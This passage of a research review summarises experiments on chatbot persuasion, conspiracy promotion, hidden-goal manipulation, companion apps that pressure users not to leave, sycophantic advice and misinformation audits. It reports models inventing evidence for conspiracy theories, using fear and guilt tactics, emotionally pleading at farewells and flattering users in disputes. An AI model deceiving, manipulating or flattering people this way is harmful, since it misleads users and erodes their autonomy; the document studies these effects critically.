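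Much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns messages tailored to the individual. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in later experiments also age, party and other details. Personalisation added 0.43 points to a base of 8.5, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. The estimate is precise enough to make a large average effect unlikely in a single chat about policy. But participants in every condition told the chatbot what they thought during the chat, so the comparison only measures the effect of giving the model information about them in advance. It doesn't test what a chatbot could do after someone had confided in it for a year.

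### Volume and accuracy

The successful methods all led models to make more claims that could be checked. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The study set language models against ordinary people and against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points, and beat the ordinary people by 8.2. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed,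 its lead over debaters who had since been coached fell to 0.0 points, give or take 1.7.

This comparison with human persuaders is needed to show amplification, because without AI the persuader would have been a person. It suggests that AI has a stronger effect on each person, at least in typed conversation, where a 300-word reply is acceptable. An AI can't outpace a canvasser on a doorstep or a friend on the telephone in the same way, because speech limits both sides.

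The extra claims were less likely to be true. Overall, an automated fact check rated 81% of the 466,769 claims in the political experiments as more accurate than not. But when GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) was told to supply facts, the share was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. It was 12.5 percentage points lower for the more persuasive tuning of GPT-4o. Selecting replies for persuasiveness lowered it by 2.2 points for the freely available models.

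Inaccurate claims increased more than these percentages suggest, because the total number of claims also rose. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to supply facts and fewer than 10 otherwise, so the number of inaccurate claims rose from roughly two to nearly ten. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and tuning would produce an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who began by disagreeing. Each conversation would contain 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate.

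The evidence suggests that lies don't persuade better than facts. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the total number of claims was held equal. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making more claims. A plausible reason, which the experiments didn't test, is that a model has a limited number of solid facts about a topic such as rail fares and starts to guess when it has to produce 25 of them. The scoring method didn't correct for this, because it ranked replies by how much they were expected to change people's minds, with no penalty for false claims.

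The accuracy figures come from a language model that checked facts using web search. Its scores correlated well with those of two professional fact-checkers (0.84), but the comparison covered only 198 messages, all from the older GPT-4o. The model may be less reliable at checking messages from the newer models, which had the largest drops in accuracy.

These results also do not directly show that AI spread false beliefs. A participant may have come to favour higher rail subsidies after reading six invented statistics, but the experiments measured her opinion of the subsidies, not whether she believed the statistics.

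### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured belief in specific factual claims. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that aircraft spray chemicals to control people's behaviour. They rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part. A fact check found 91% of the theories false and 2% true. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, they allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

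The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o and found almost the same result, with belief rising by 11.9 points and falling by 12.9. OpenAI's safeguards made no visible difference, as the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

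These experiments had no control group that talked about an unrelated topic, so a general drift in people's answers could have inflated one of the two figures and shrunk the other. That drift couldn't have produced the gap of about 25 points between the groups.

The averages also don't show that large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The chatbot persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, but it was better at getting people to abandon one altogether.

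People preferred the chatbot that misled them. In both experiments they rated its arguments as stronger and found it more informative and less adversarial. This makes sense, because they had picked a theory they already half believed and the other chatbot told them it was wrong. Their preference is another reason to doubt that user ratings will expose a misleading model.

Costello and colleagues told all participants afterwards that the AI might have used false information, and a second chatbot, which had the transcript, rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. So beliefs acquired this way are not especially hard to correct. But few people who pick up a false belief from a chatbot get such a detailed rebuttal minutes later, based on the whole conversation. Because the researchers had to correct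 everyone immediately, they couldn't measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

### Truthful instructions, selected truths and refusals

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds, to a 4.6-point increase in belief, but hardly changed its ability to debunk them (an 11-point decrease). The instruction worked partly by changing what the chatbot argued for. In 15% of the conversations, it didn't make the case for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it while laying out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

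In the rest, the chatbot did argue for the theory and kept about 64% of its earlier effect, though only about 6% of its claims were now clearly false. It misled people by choosing which true facts to present. For example, it could mention a real government cover-up from the past and leave out why the case at hand is different. The factual chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation misled in the same way, and this experiment showed the effect in real people.

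This result seems to conflict with the finding that lies add nothing to political persuasion, probably because the subjects differ. A model can find plenty of true things to say for or against a higher minimum wage, so being honest barely weakens its case. It can find far fewer true things to say in support of the claim that the moon landing was faked. Honesty would then mainly handicap people who argue for something false, as a safeguard should.

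The fourth experiment compared four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. The table shows how each version behaved when told to promote a theory. Belief is in points on the 100-point scale, and the last column gives the share of claims rated false in the fact check.

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
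| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 85% | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in most conversations, and belief in it fell. A capable model can therefore resist this kind of misuse, though the other three developers had released models that didn't. The table is also consistent with the view that lying isn't what makes models persuasive, since Claude told the fewest lies of the three compliant models and changed people's beliefs at least as much as the others. This is only weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

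Participants in the same experiment wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to publish it. After a debunking conversation, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22. Conversations promoting the theory had a much smaller effect. Claude and Grok each raised the share of supportive posts by about 9 points, which might be due to chance, and Gemini raised it by about 4.

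Costello and colleagues calculate that debunking shifted posts 28 times as much as promotion did, but that ratio includes conversations in which GPT-5.2 refused to promote anything. Among chatbots that complied, the ratio was about three. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they privately believe, since sharing nonsense can damage their reputation.

People seem to hold back a dubious belief they have only just acquired. If they also do so outside the laboratory, such beliefs will spread less widely. The contagion model by Bos and Bosi doesn't include this effect, since all errors in it spread from person to person at the same rate. However, these posts were never published, and a person who wouldn't post a theory might well repeat it to a neighbour.

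### A friendly manner

Unlike the chatbots in these experiments, which argued a case, Margaret's passed on a falsehood simply by answering a question. When a chatbot does this, its style may matter more than its arguments. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false answer, for example that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Those who got the answer in a more conversational style found it more credible.

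Liao and Sundar also tested ways to get people to check the answer. A small warning icon had no effect on its own. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer, and nearly half of those offered the button clicked it. This makes a button look better than an icon, although people who chose to click may have been more suspicious to begin with. The experiment also used a single question that participants hadn't thought of themselves. Someone with cancer might be more desperate to believe the answer about ginger, or much more likely to ask a doctor about it.

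### Using the same power against false beliefs

Chatbots can also move people towards the truth, and most experiments with conspiracy theories began with that aim. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) examined why this works by recruiting 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and removing possible causes of the effect one at a time. Some participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, so it could not pass for a neutral party. Others were told the conversation was a debate, which removed the friendly setting. Other versions roughly halved the length of the replies, or told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them. The effect persisted through all these changes and shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or argument.

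This is encouraging for autonomy as well as accuracy. Influence that depends on reasons, and persists when people know about it, looks much more like rational persuasion than manipulation. But a listener usually can't tell good evidence from invented evidence during a chat, so a liar can persuade people in the same way.

A single message worked about as well as a whole dialogue here. This appears to contradict the political experiments, where conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a written message. The 200-word limit on the political messages may have made them less persuasive. The message here also answered the reasons the participant had just given for believing the theory. Persuasion may depend on addressing a person's actual reasons, and a conversation is one way to find out what they are.

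Debunking is harder when the facts are not yet known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points compared with a chat about something else, and by about 6 points compared with a list of the known facts. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging people to wait for it.

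The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after talking to the debunking AI about the first assassination attempt on Trump, participants were less inclined to see a cover-up behind a second one. The Kirk experiment showed no such effect a month later on beliefs about a new mass shooting, though agreement with conspiracy theories in general was slightly lower.

### From paid conversations to daily life

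Nearly all of these results come from paid participants who discussed an assigned topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. In the formula for expected harm, the experiments estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed and how strong its effect is. They fix the number of attempts at one per person, but in daily life that number could be close to zero.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot app with the usual features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of this second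 group had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy were on a ballot, these shifts would correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points of the vote, respectively. Both tests drew on the same pool of people and covered the same issue, so the gap can't be due to an unusual sample.

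This is partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the users with the hidden instruction had seen the policy mentioned. Even after Velez and colleagues added suggested topics and an economic news story to the app, 40% never encountered it. But rarity can't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect on people who did get a persuasive conversation was still only 0.068. The chatbot's remarks on the policy had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version, so they lacked the volume that makes AI persuasive. Users with the hidden instruction also rated the app as slightly more biased and were less keen to go on using it, although they used it about as much as the others did during the experiment.

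This is the strongest evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change its users' minds, and it should lower anyone's estimate of that risk. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and few Americans have firm views on the policy, both of which favoured persuasion. But the instruction was deliberately restrained and nobody had tuned the model for persuasion, which held the chatbot back. A one-point effect, if real, could also decide a close election.

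The result applies less well where people start the conversation themselves. A man in an online romance with a fraudster's chatbot has already agreed to weeks of long, attentive messages, so the fraudster doesn't have to wait for a chance to mention money. The same is true when a falsehood answers the user's own question. Margaret asked about her savings and was ready to act on the answer. When people ask, the number of attempts depends on how often they ask and how often the answer is wrong. An experiment that supplies both the question and the falsehood can't measure those rates.

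## Experiments on manipulation, dependence and independent judgement

Chatbots can also lead people to bad decisions by playing on their fears or by agreeing with what they already want to do. Comparing people's beliefs before and after a conversation misses much of this, so researchers have also recorded which tactics a chatbot uses, what people then do with their money, and how they feel about their friends after some weeks of using the chatbot.

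### Influence with money at stake

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each participant made one decision. Some rated their support for a public policy from 0 to 100. Others divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a steady investment fund and a risky one. The rest chose between a stronger nutritional supplement and a safer one.

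About a third of the participants then read six cards that favoured one option. The others discussed the decision with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while Gemini had hidden instructions to argue for one of the options. In one version, it also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt. In the other, it had only the hidden goal and instructions not to deceive people or make things up.

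A belief flip means that a person who began on the other side of the midpoint crossed to the favoured side. Belief strengthening means that a person who began neutral or on the favoured side moved at least half the remaining distance towards the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

Participants then made a choice that they believed involved real money. In the policy trials, they could give part of a bonus, worth $3 in the United States, to a campaign group that shared their final opinion. In the finance trials, they could keep an extra dollar or invest it in the plan they had just chosen. In the health trials, they could spend some of their bonus on a trial of their chosen supplement. Akbulut and colleagues had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

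They report the results as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people flipped after talking to the model with manipulative instructions and 175 did not, so the odds of flipping were 1.87. After reading the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. The ratio of these odds is 3.44, where 1 would mean no difference. Odds ratios can sound larger than the differences they describe. Here, 65% of people flipped after talking to the model, less than double the 35% who flipped after reading the cards.

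The table shows the share of people with each outcome, with odds ratios in brackets.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with only a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
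| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: staked the extra money | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The odds ratio for finance is high partly because the finance cards were so weak. After talking to the manipulative model, more people strengthened their belief in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but the odds ratio was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance. The ratios compare the chatbot with a particular set of cards, so they are a poor guide to which subjects people are easiest to manipulate on. Akbulut and colleagues accept that differences between the cards could explain part of the pattern.

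The effects on money were smaller, and they were statistically significant only in finance. Even there, it isn't clear that the extra investors made a mistake. They believed that the dollar might double, stay the same or halve. If doubling and halving are equally likely, the average result is a gain, so investing the dollar is reasonable. The trial shows that a conversation can change a choice with small stakes, but not that the choice was bad or that people had become less able to choose for themselves.

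The results also varied by country. Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen their beliefs on policy and health, but more likely to act, by signing a petition, asking for an adviser or giving up money. A test on Americans alone would have missed this difference, and most of the other experiments on chatbots and personal advice included only Americans.

### Why more manipulation did not bring more influence

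Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and pressure to conform. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given a hidden goal but not told to use them. A model can therefore manipulate people just because it has something to promote. In extra conversations with simulated participants, the rate was 22.3% with a hidden goal and 1.9% when the model was told to help the participant decide.

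The tactics were more than three times as common under the manipulative instructions, yet people changed their minds about equally often (49% and 46%). One explanation is that some tactics backfire. People were less likely to side with the model at the end of conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when the model maligned another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. Counting all eight tactics together would hide these opposite effects.

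But these are only correlations. A model may try guilt because a person has already refused to change their mind, rather than the guilt causing the refusal. Ordinary arguments may also have produced most of the effect under both sets of instructions, as the experiments on political persuasion would suggest. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive the same arguments with or without the guilt.

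The counts are also somewhat unreliable. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched human raters only 57% of the time on difficult ones. Errors like these tend to make any real link between tactics and belief look weaker than it is.

The manipulative instructions sometimes made a difference in finance and health, producing more belief strengthening in both subjects and more belief flips in health. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows whether the tactics caused these differences.

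The strangest result is that the model with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at strengthening people's preference for a supplement. The health cards were unusually persuasive. They were presented as focus-group reviews, including one from a supposed user who was "out cold in 15 minutes", whereas the finance cards gave analysts' opinions. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive on health and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy.

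Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in health safeguards kept it close to the few facts in its instructions. If so, the safeguards had the useful side effect of making the model less effective at selling the supplements. Another possibility is that it had little to add about the two supplements because they don't exist.

### Messages that delay a goodbye

Researchers set the hidden goals in these trials, but the makers of companion apps have their own goal of keeping people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user tries to leave. In three collections of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell such as "gtg" or "talk to you later". Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so engaged users often give the app a clear signal that they are about to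 leave.

They then tested six companion apps. On each app, a language model played the user in 200 conversations, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye. Two people read the replies to the goodbyes and marked those that used emotional pressure to keep the user there. The share marked was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The paper's summary also calls the goodbyes "1,200 real farewells", although the language model sent them all.

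Still, the difference between Flourish and PolyBuzz shows that an app can offer company without pleading with users to stay, and that such pleas depend at least partly on design. It doesn't show that anyone at PolyBuzz wrote the pleas on purpose. A character that has learned to imitate needy people in fiction might produce them without being instructed to.

To test whether such messages keep people in the chat, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes. Everyone then said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. The control group, who received an ordinary goodbye, stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When Jessie wrote that there was one more thing she wanted to say, people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They stayed for 42 seconds after a guilt-inducing plea ("I exist solely for you, remember?")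 and for 63 seconds after a message in which Jessie described grabbing them by the arm.

People who received the curious message reported more curiosity, which statistically accounted for part of the extra time they stayed. Anger was associated with extra messages but not with extra time, which fits people who write a quick retort and leave. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. Among people who kept writing after a manipulative message, three quarters repeated that they were leaving and 43% were polite about it. Some reassured the software that it had been good company.

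Participants stayed after saying they were leaving, but the researchers had told them to say it. After 15 minutes, a notice appeared and participants picked a farewell from a list. Many may have had no particular wish to go, so their staying does not directly measure lost autonomy. The paper also claims that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, a figure that is high in large part because the baseline was close to zero. The largest effect on time spent was 82 seconds.

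The experiment does not show whether the extra minute matters. For someone who says goodnight to a companion app every evening, a minute could turn into an hour, or the tactic could stop working within a week. De Freitas and colleagues also found that people who saw these tactics were more inclined to abandon the app and to speak badly of it. These reactions were strongest when the wording was coercive or needy, so companies may drop those lines for commercial reasons and keep the one about having something more to say, which worked best.

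### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how people are affected by talking to a chatbot about their personal conflicts. They began with 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 cases. On average, 11 language models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of them.

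In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read an AI reply that either defended or criticised their behaviour. In another, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions made the chatbot either sycophantic or critical. The table shows the difference between the sycophantic and critical versions on scales from 1 to 7.

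| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People who discussed a real dispute also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. They rated its competence 8% higher and its morality 9% higher, and their stated likelihood of returning with a similar question was 13% higher. They called it objective or fair about as often as other participants described the critical chatbot that way. This is evidence against the idea that people will recognise and discount flattery.

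However, the design makes the size of the effects hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had no neutral chatbot and no group that used no chatbot. The one-point gap in the real disputes is therefore between people who were praised and people who were condemned, and in principle all of it could come from the condemned people losing confidence.

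It is also unclear which participants got better advice. Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some of the participants who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. If Margaret's brother really was rude, a chatbot that persuaded her to apologise would not have helped her.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), whose team includes Cheng and Lee, added the missing comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They used a neutral chatbot that set out several points of view without taking sides, and had a second language model remove any remaining flattery. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or make them less willing to see that person's side, than a neutral conversation did.

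This experiment measured blame, which is not quite the same as believing oneself in the right, and it did not use Cheng and colleagues' measure of repair, so its null result doesn't overturn the earlier one. But it makes it more likely that the critical chatbot produced a good part of the gap in the earlier study. The earlier figures are therefore best treated as an upper limit on how much ordinary flattery harms judgement.

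Flattery did affect how people thought about talking to others. In another of the experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot and then predicted how a conversation about it with a friend, relative or partner would go. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need more effort to make themselves understood and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through. The effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations). These results suggest that Margaret might well not have rung her brother that evening, but the experiment measured only expectations, not whether people called anyone.

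People also choose flattery when they can compare it with alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to explain that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Letting people choose a chatbot's personality would therefore probably do little to reduce sycophancy, although nearly half of the participants picked something else.

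### Several weeks with a chatbot

A habit of dependence or damage to a friendship would take more than one conversation to develop, so Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do some harm.

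By the end of the experiment, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They also felt almost as well understood by it as by other people, with a gap of 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot. Satisfaction with real-life social contact was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group.

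Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends seemed worse when compared with software that never needs anything explained twice. This fits their finding that the narrower gap accounts for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But they randomly assigned only the chatbots, not how understood people felt, so the causation could run the other way. Someone who has fallen out with her friends may find the chatbot more understanding as a result.

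Several feared effects did not appear. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and they were no more certain of their views or inclined to think themselves better than the average person. Their humility about their own opinions, the study's closest measure of independent judgement, was no lower. The study measured reliance as where people would turn for advice. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, and the difference of 0.19 points was small.

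The trial's comparison with having no chatbot is also weak. The satisfaction ratings came from weekly surveys, but the group with no chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. The trial can therefore show that a sycophantic chatbot is worse for satisfaction than a neutral one, but not whether having either chatbot is worse than having none. That second comparison is needed to tell whether AI amplifies harm.

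The sycophantic chatbot made people feel better right after a conversation, but over three weeks their emotional well-being was no different from other chatbot users'. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier trials of similar length. One of these, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), adjusted how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users across 20 daily sessions.

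*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of loneliness and emotional dependence by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. The measure of emotional dependence covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it.

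On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so either change could be due to the time of year, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays as a possible cause.

The differences between the assigned versions were small and, contrary to a common worry, a more human manner did not automatically create more attachment. At the same amount of use, people who talked to the expressive voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed. Conversations about personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than conversations on topics people chose freely.

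Even these comparisons need care, because people with the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, while people who typed used it for 4.4. To compare the groups at equal use, the analysis has to match fairly keen typists with fairly reluctant talkers, who may differ in other ways. Random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison once researchers adjust for something the assignment affected, such as usage.

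People who used the chatbot longest each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after accounting for their starting levels. This finding has attracted the most concern, but nobody assigned these people to heavy use, and troubles that began during the trial could have caused both the use and the loneliness. A trial that randomly limited people's time with the chatbot could test whether heavy use causes these outcomes.

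Both trials also studied people who were mostly doing fine. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial scored 1.45 out of 5 for emotional dependence after their first week, and 71.5% had never used a companion app. In the three-week trial, the effects of sycophancy were no stronger among people with weak social networks, which is evidence against the idea that flattery mainly harms isolated people. It is much weaker evidence about people in acute grief or psychosis, since few of them sign up for a month of daily surveys.

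### Dependence, skill and autonomy

A high score for dependence may not indicate harm. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) object that researchers, companies and regulators too readily treat a lasting attachment to a chatbot as the user's mistake. Many such users know that they are talking to software. Bye and Kuhlmann also argue that, without the chatbot, some isolated or neurodivergent people would have no one to talk to.

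They point to the reaction when OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2026, a decision they say affected about 800,000 users. Many users complained that they had lost something important to them, and commentators took the complaints as proof of unhealthy dependence. If complaining is treated as a symptom of dependence, users have no way to show that the attachment was good for them.

This is a fair criticism of the scales. A widower who would miss his choir also scores high on distress at separation, and nobody thinks he needs treatment. But Bye and Kuhlmann's argument is about who gets to interpret an attachment, and they offer no evidence that attached users are better off. They also accept that companies can engineer attachment for profit. Users can reliably describe what a chatbot means to them, but they are less reliable about what causes them to stay. In the goodbye experiment, hardly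 any participants could have known that they would have left a minute earlier if the chatbot's last line had been different.

None of these trials measured the effect of AI use on skill. A person could score low on every scale of emotional dependence and still be unable to do her job when the software is down. To measure skill, researchers would have to let people work with AI help, take it away, and then set them the same task as people who never had it. The drop in doctors' unaided ability to detect tumours, mentioned earlier, is a finding of this general kind. Advice about a quarrel is a poor subject for such a test because it has no agreed right answer.

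Autonomy is even harder to measure, because it depends on whether people would notice if a chatbot's advice stopped serving their interests, and none of the trials tested this. Researchers could test it directly by having a chatbot give regular users good advice for some weeks, then give both them and newcomers harmless but plainly bad advice, and comparing how often each group rejects it.

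## Misinformation found in public chatbots and in circulation

Researchers audit public chatbots to estimate how often they give false answers such as Margaret's figure for deposit guarantees. Chatbots' answers reach many people. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports on a survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that 10% of respondents to an international Reuters Institute survey used chatbots for news.

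### What the audits found

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an audit by the American public broadcaster NPR, covered search engines as well as chatbots. NPR's partner NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each one, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to four search engines. They also collected the AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo show above their links.

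NPR checked whether each answer corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its source accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It classed an answer that did all three as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and anything in between as muddled. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. Every chatbot rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Meta AI did worse with a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. It credited the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never ran it, and said only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

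For the comparison with search, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while AI summaries failed more often. The scoring was generous to search engines, since one accurate link was enough for a pass even if most people would have clicked on another. The scoring therefore probably doesn't explain why chatbots did better than search engines, though 15 narratives is a small sample.

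This counts against the claim that chatbots amplify state propaganda, at least for people who would otherwise have used a search engine. The summaries are more worrying because people see them without asking for them, and Google's users can't turn them off. Google's summaries debunked the narratives most of the time, Bing's usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that such questions are rare and unlike normal use. That is a good reason not to treat the failure rate as an average for all searches, but people who do ask these questions are still exposed to the failures.

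The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, reported worse results. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. Advanced Television reports that they found a significant problem in 45% of answers and a problem with sources in 31%. According to the EBU (2025), 20% of answers had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers. If all four assistants gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

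The EBU was still citing this study in July 2026, but the assistants have changed since 2025. They had already improved somewhat between an earlier BBC study and this one. The broadcasters also compete with the assistants for audiences, so they have an interest in the result.

NewsGuard regularly audits chatbots for misinformation. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of their responses in August 2024 and in 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so the share of responses that debunked the claim must have risen from 51% to 65%. A little under half of the extra answers were therefore right. Whether users are better off depends on what they did after a refusal, since some would have found the truth elsewhere and others would have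 gone on believing the claim.

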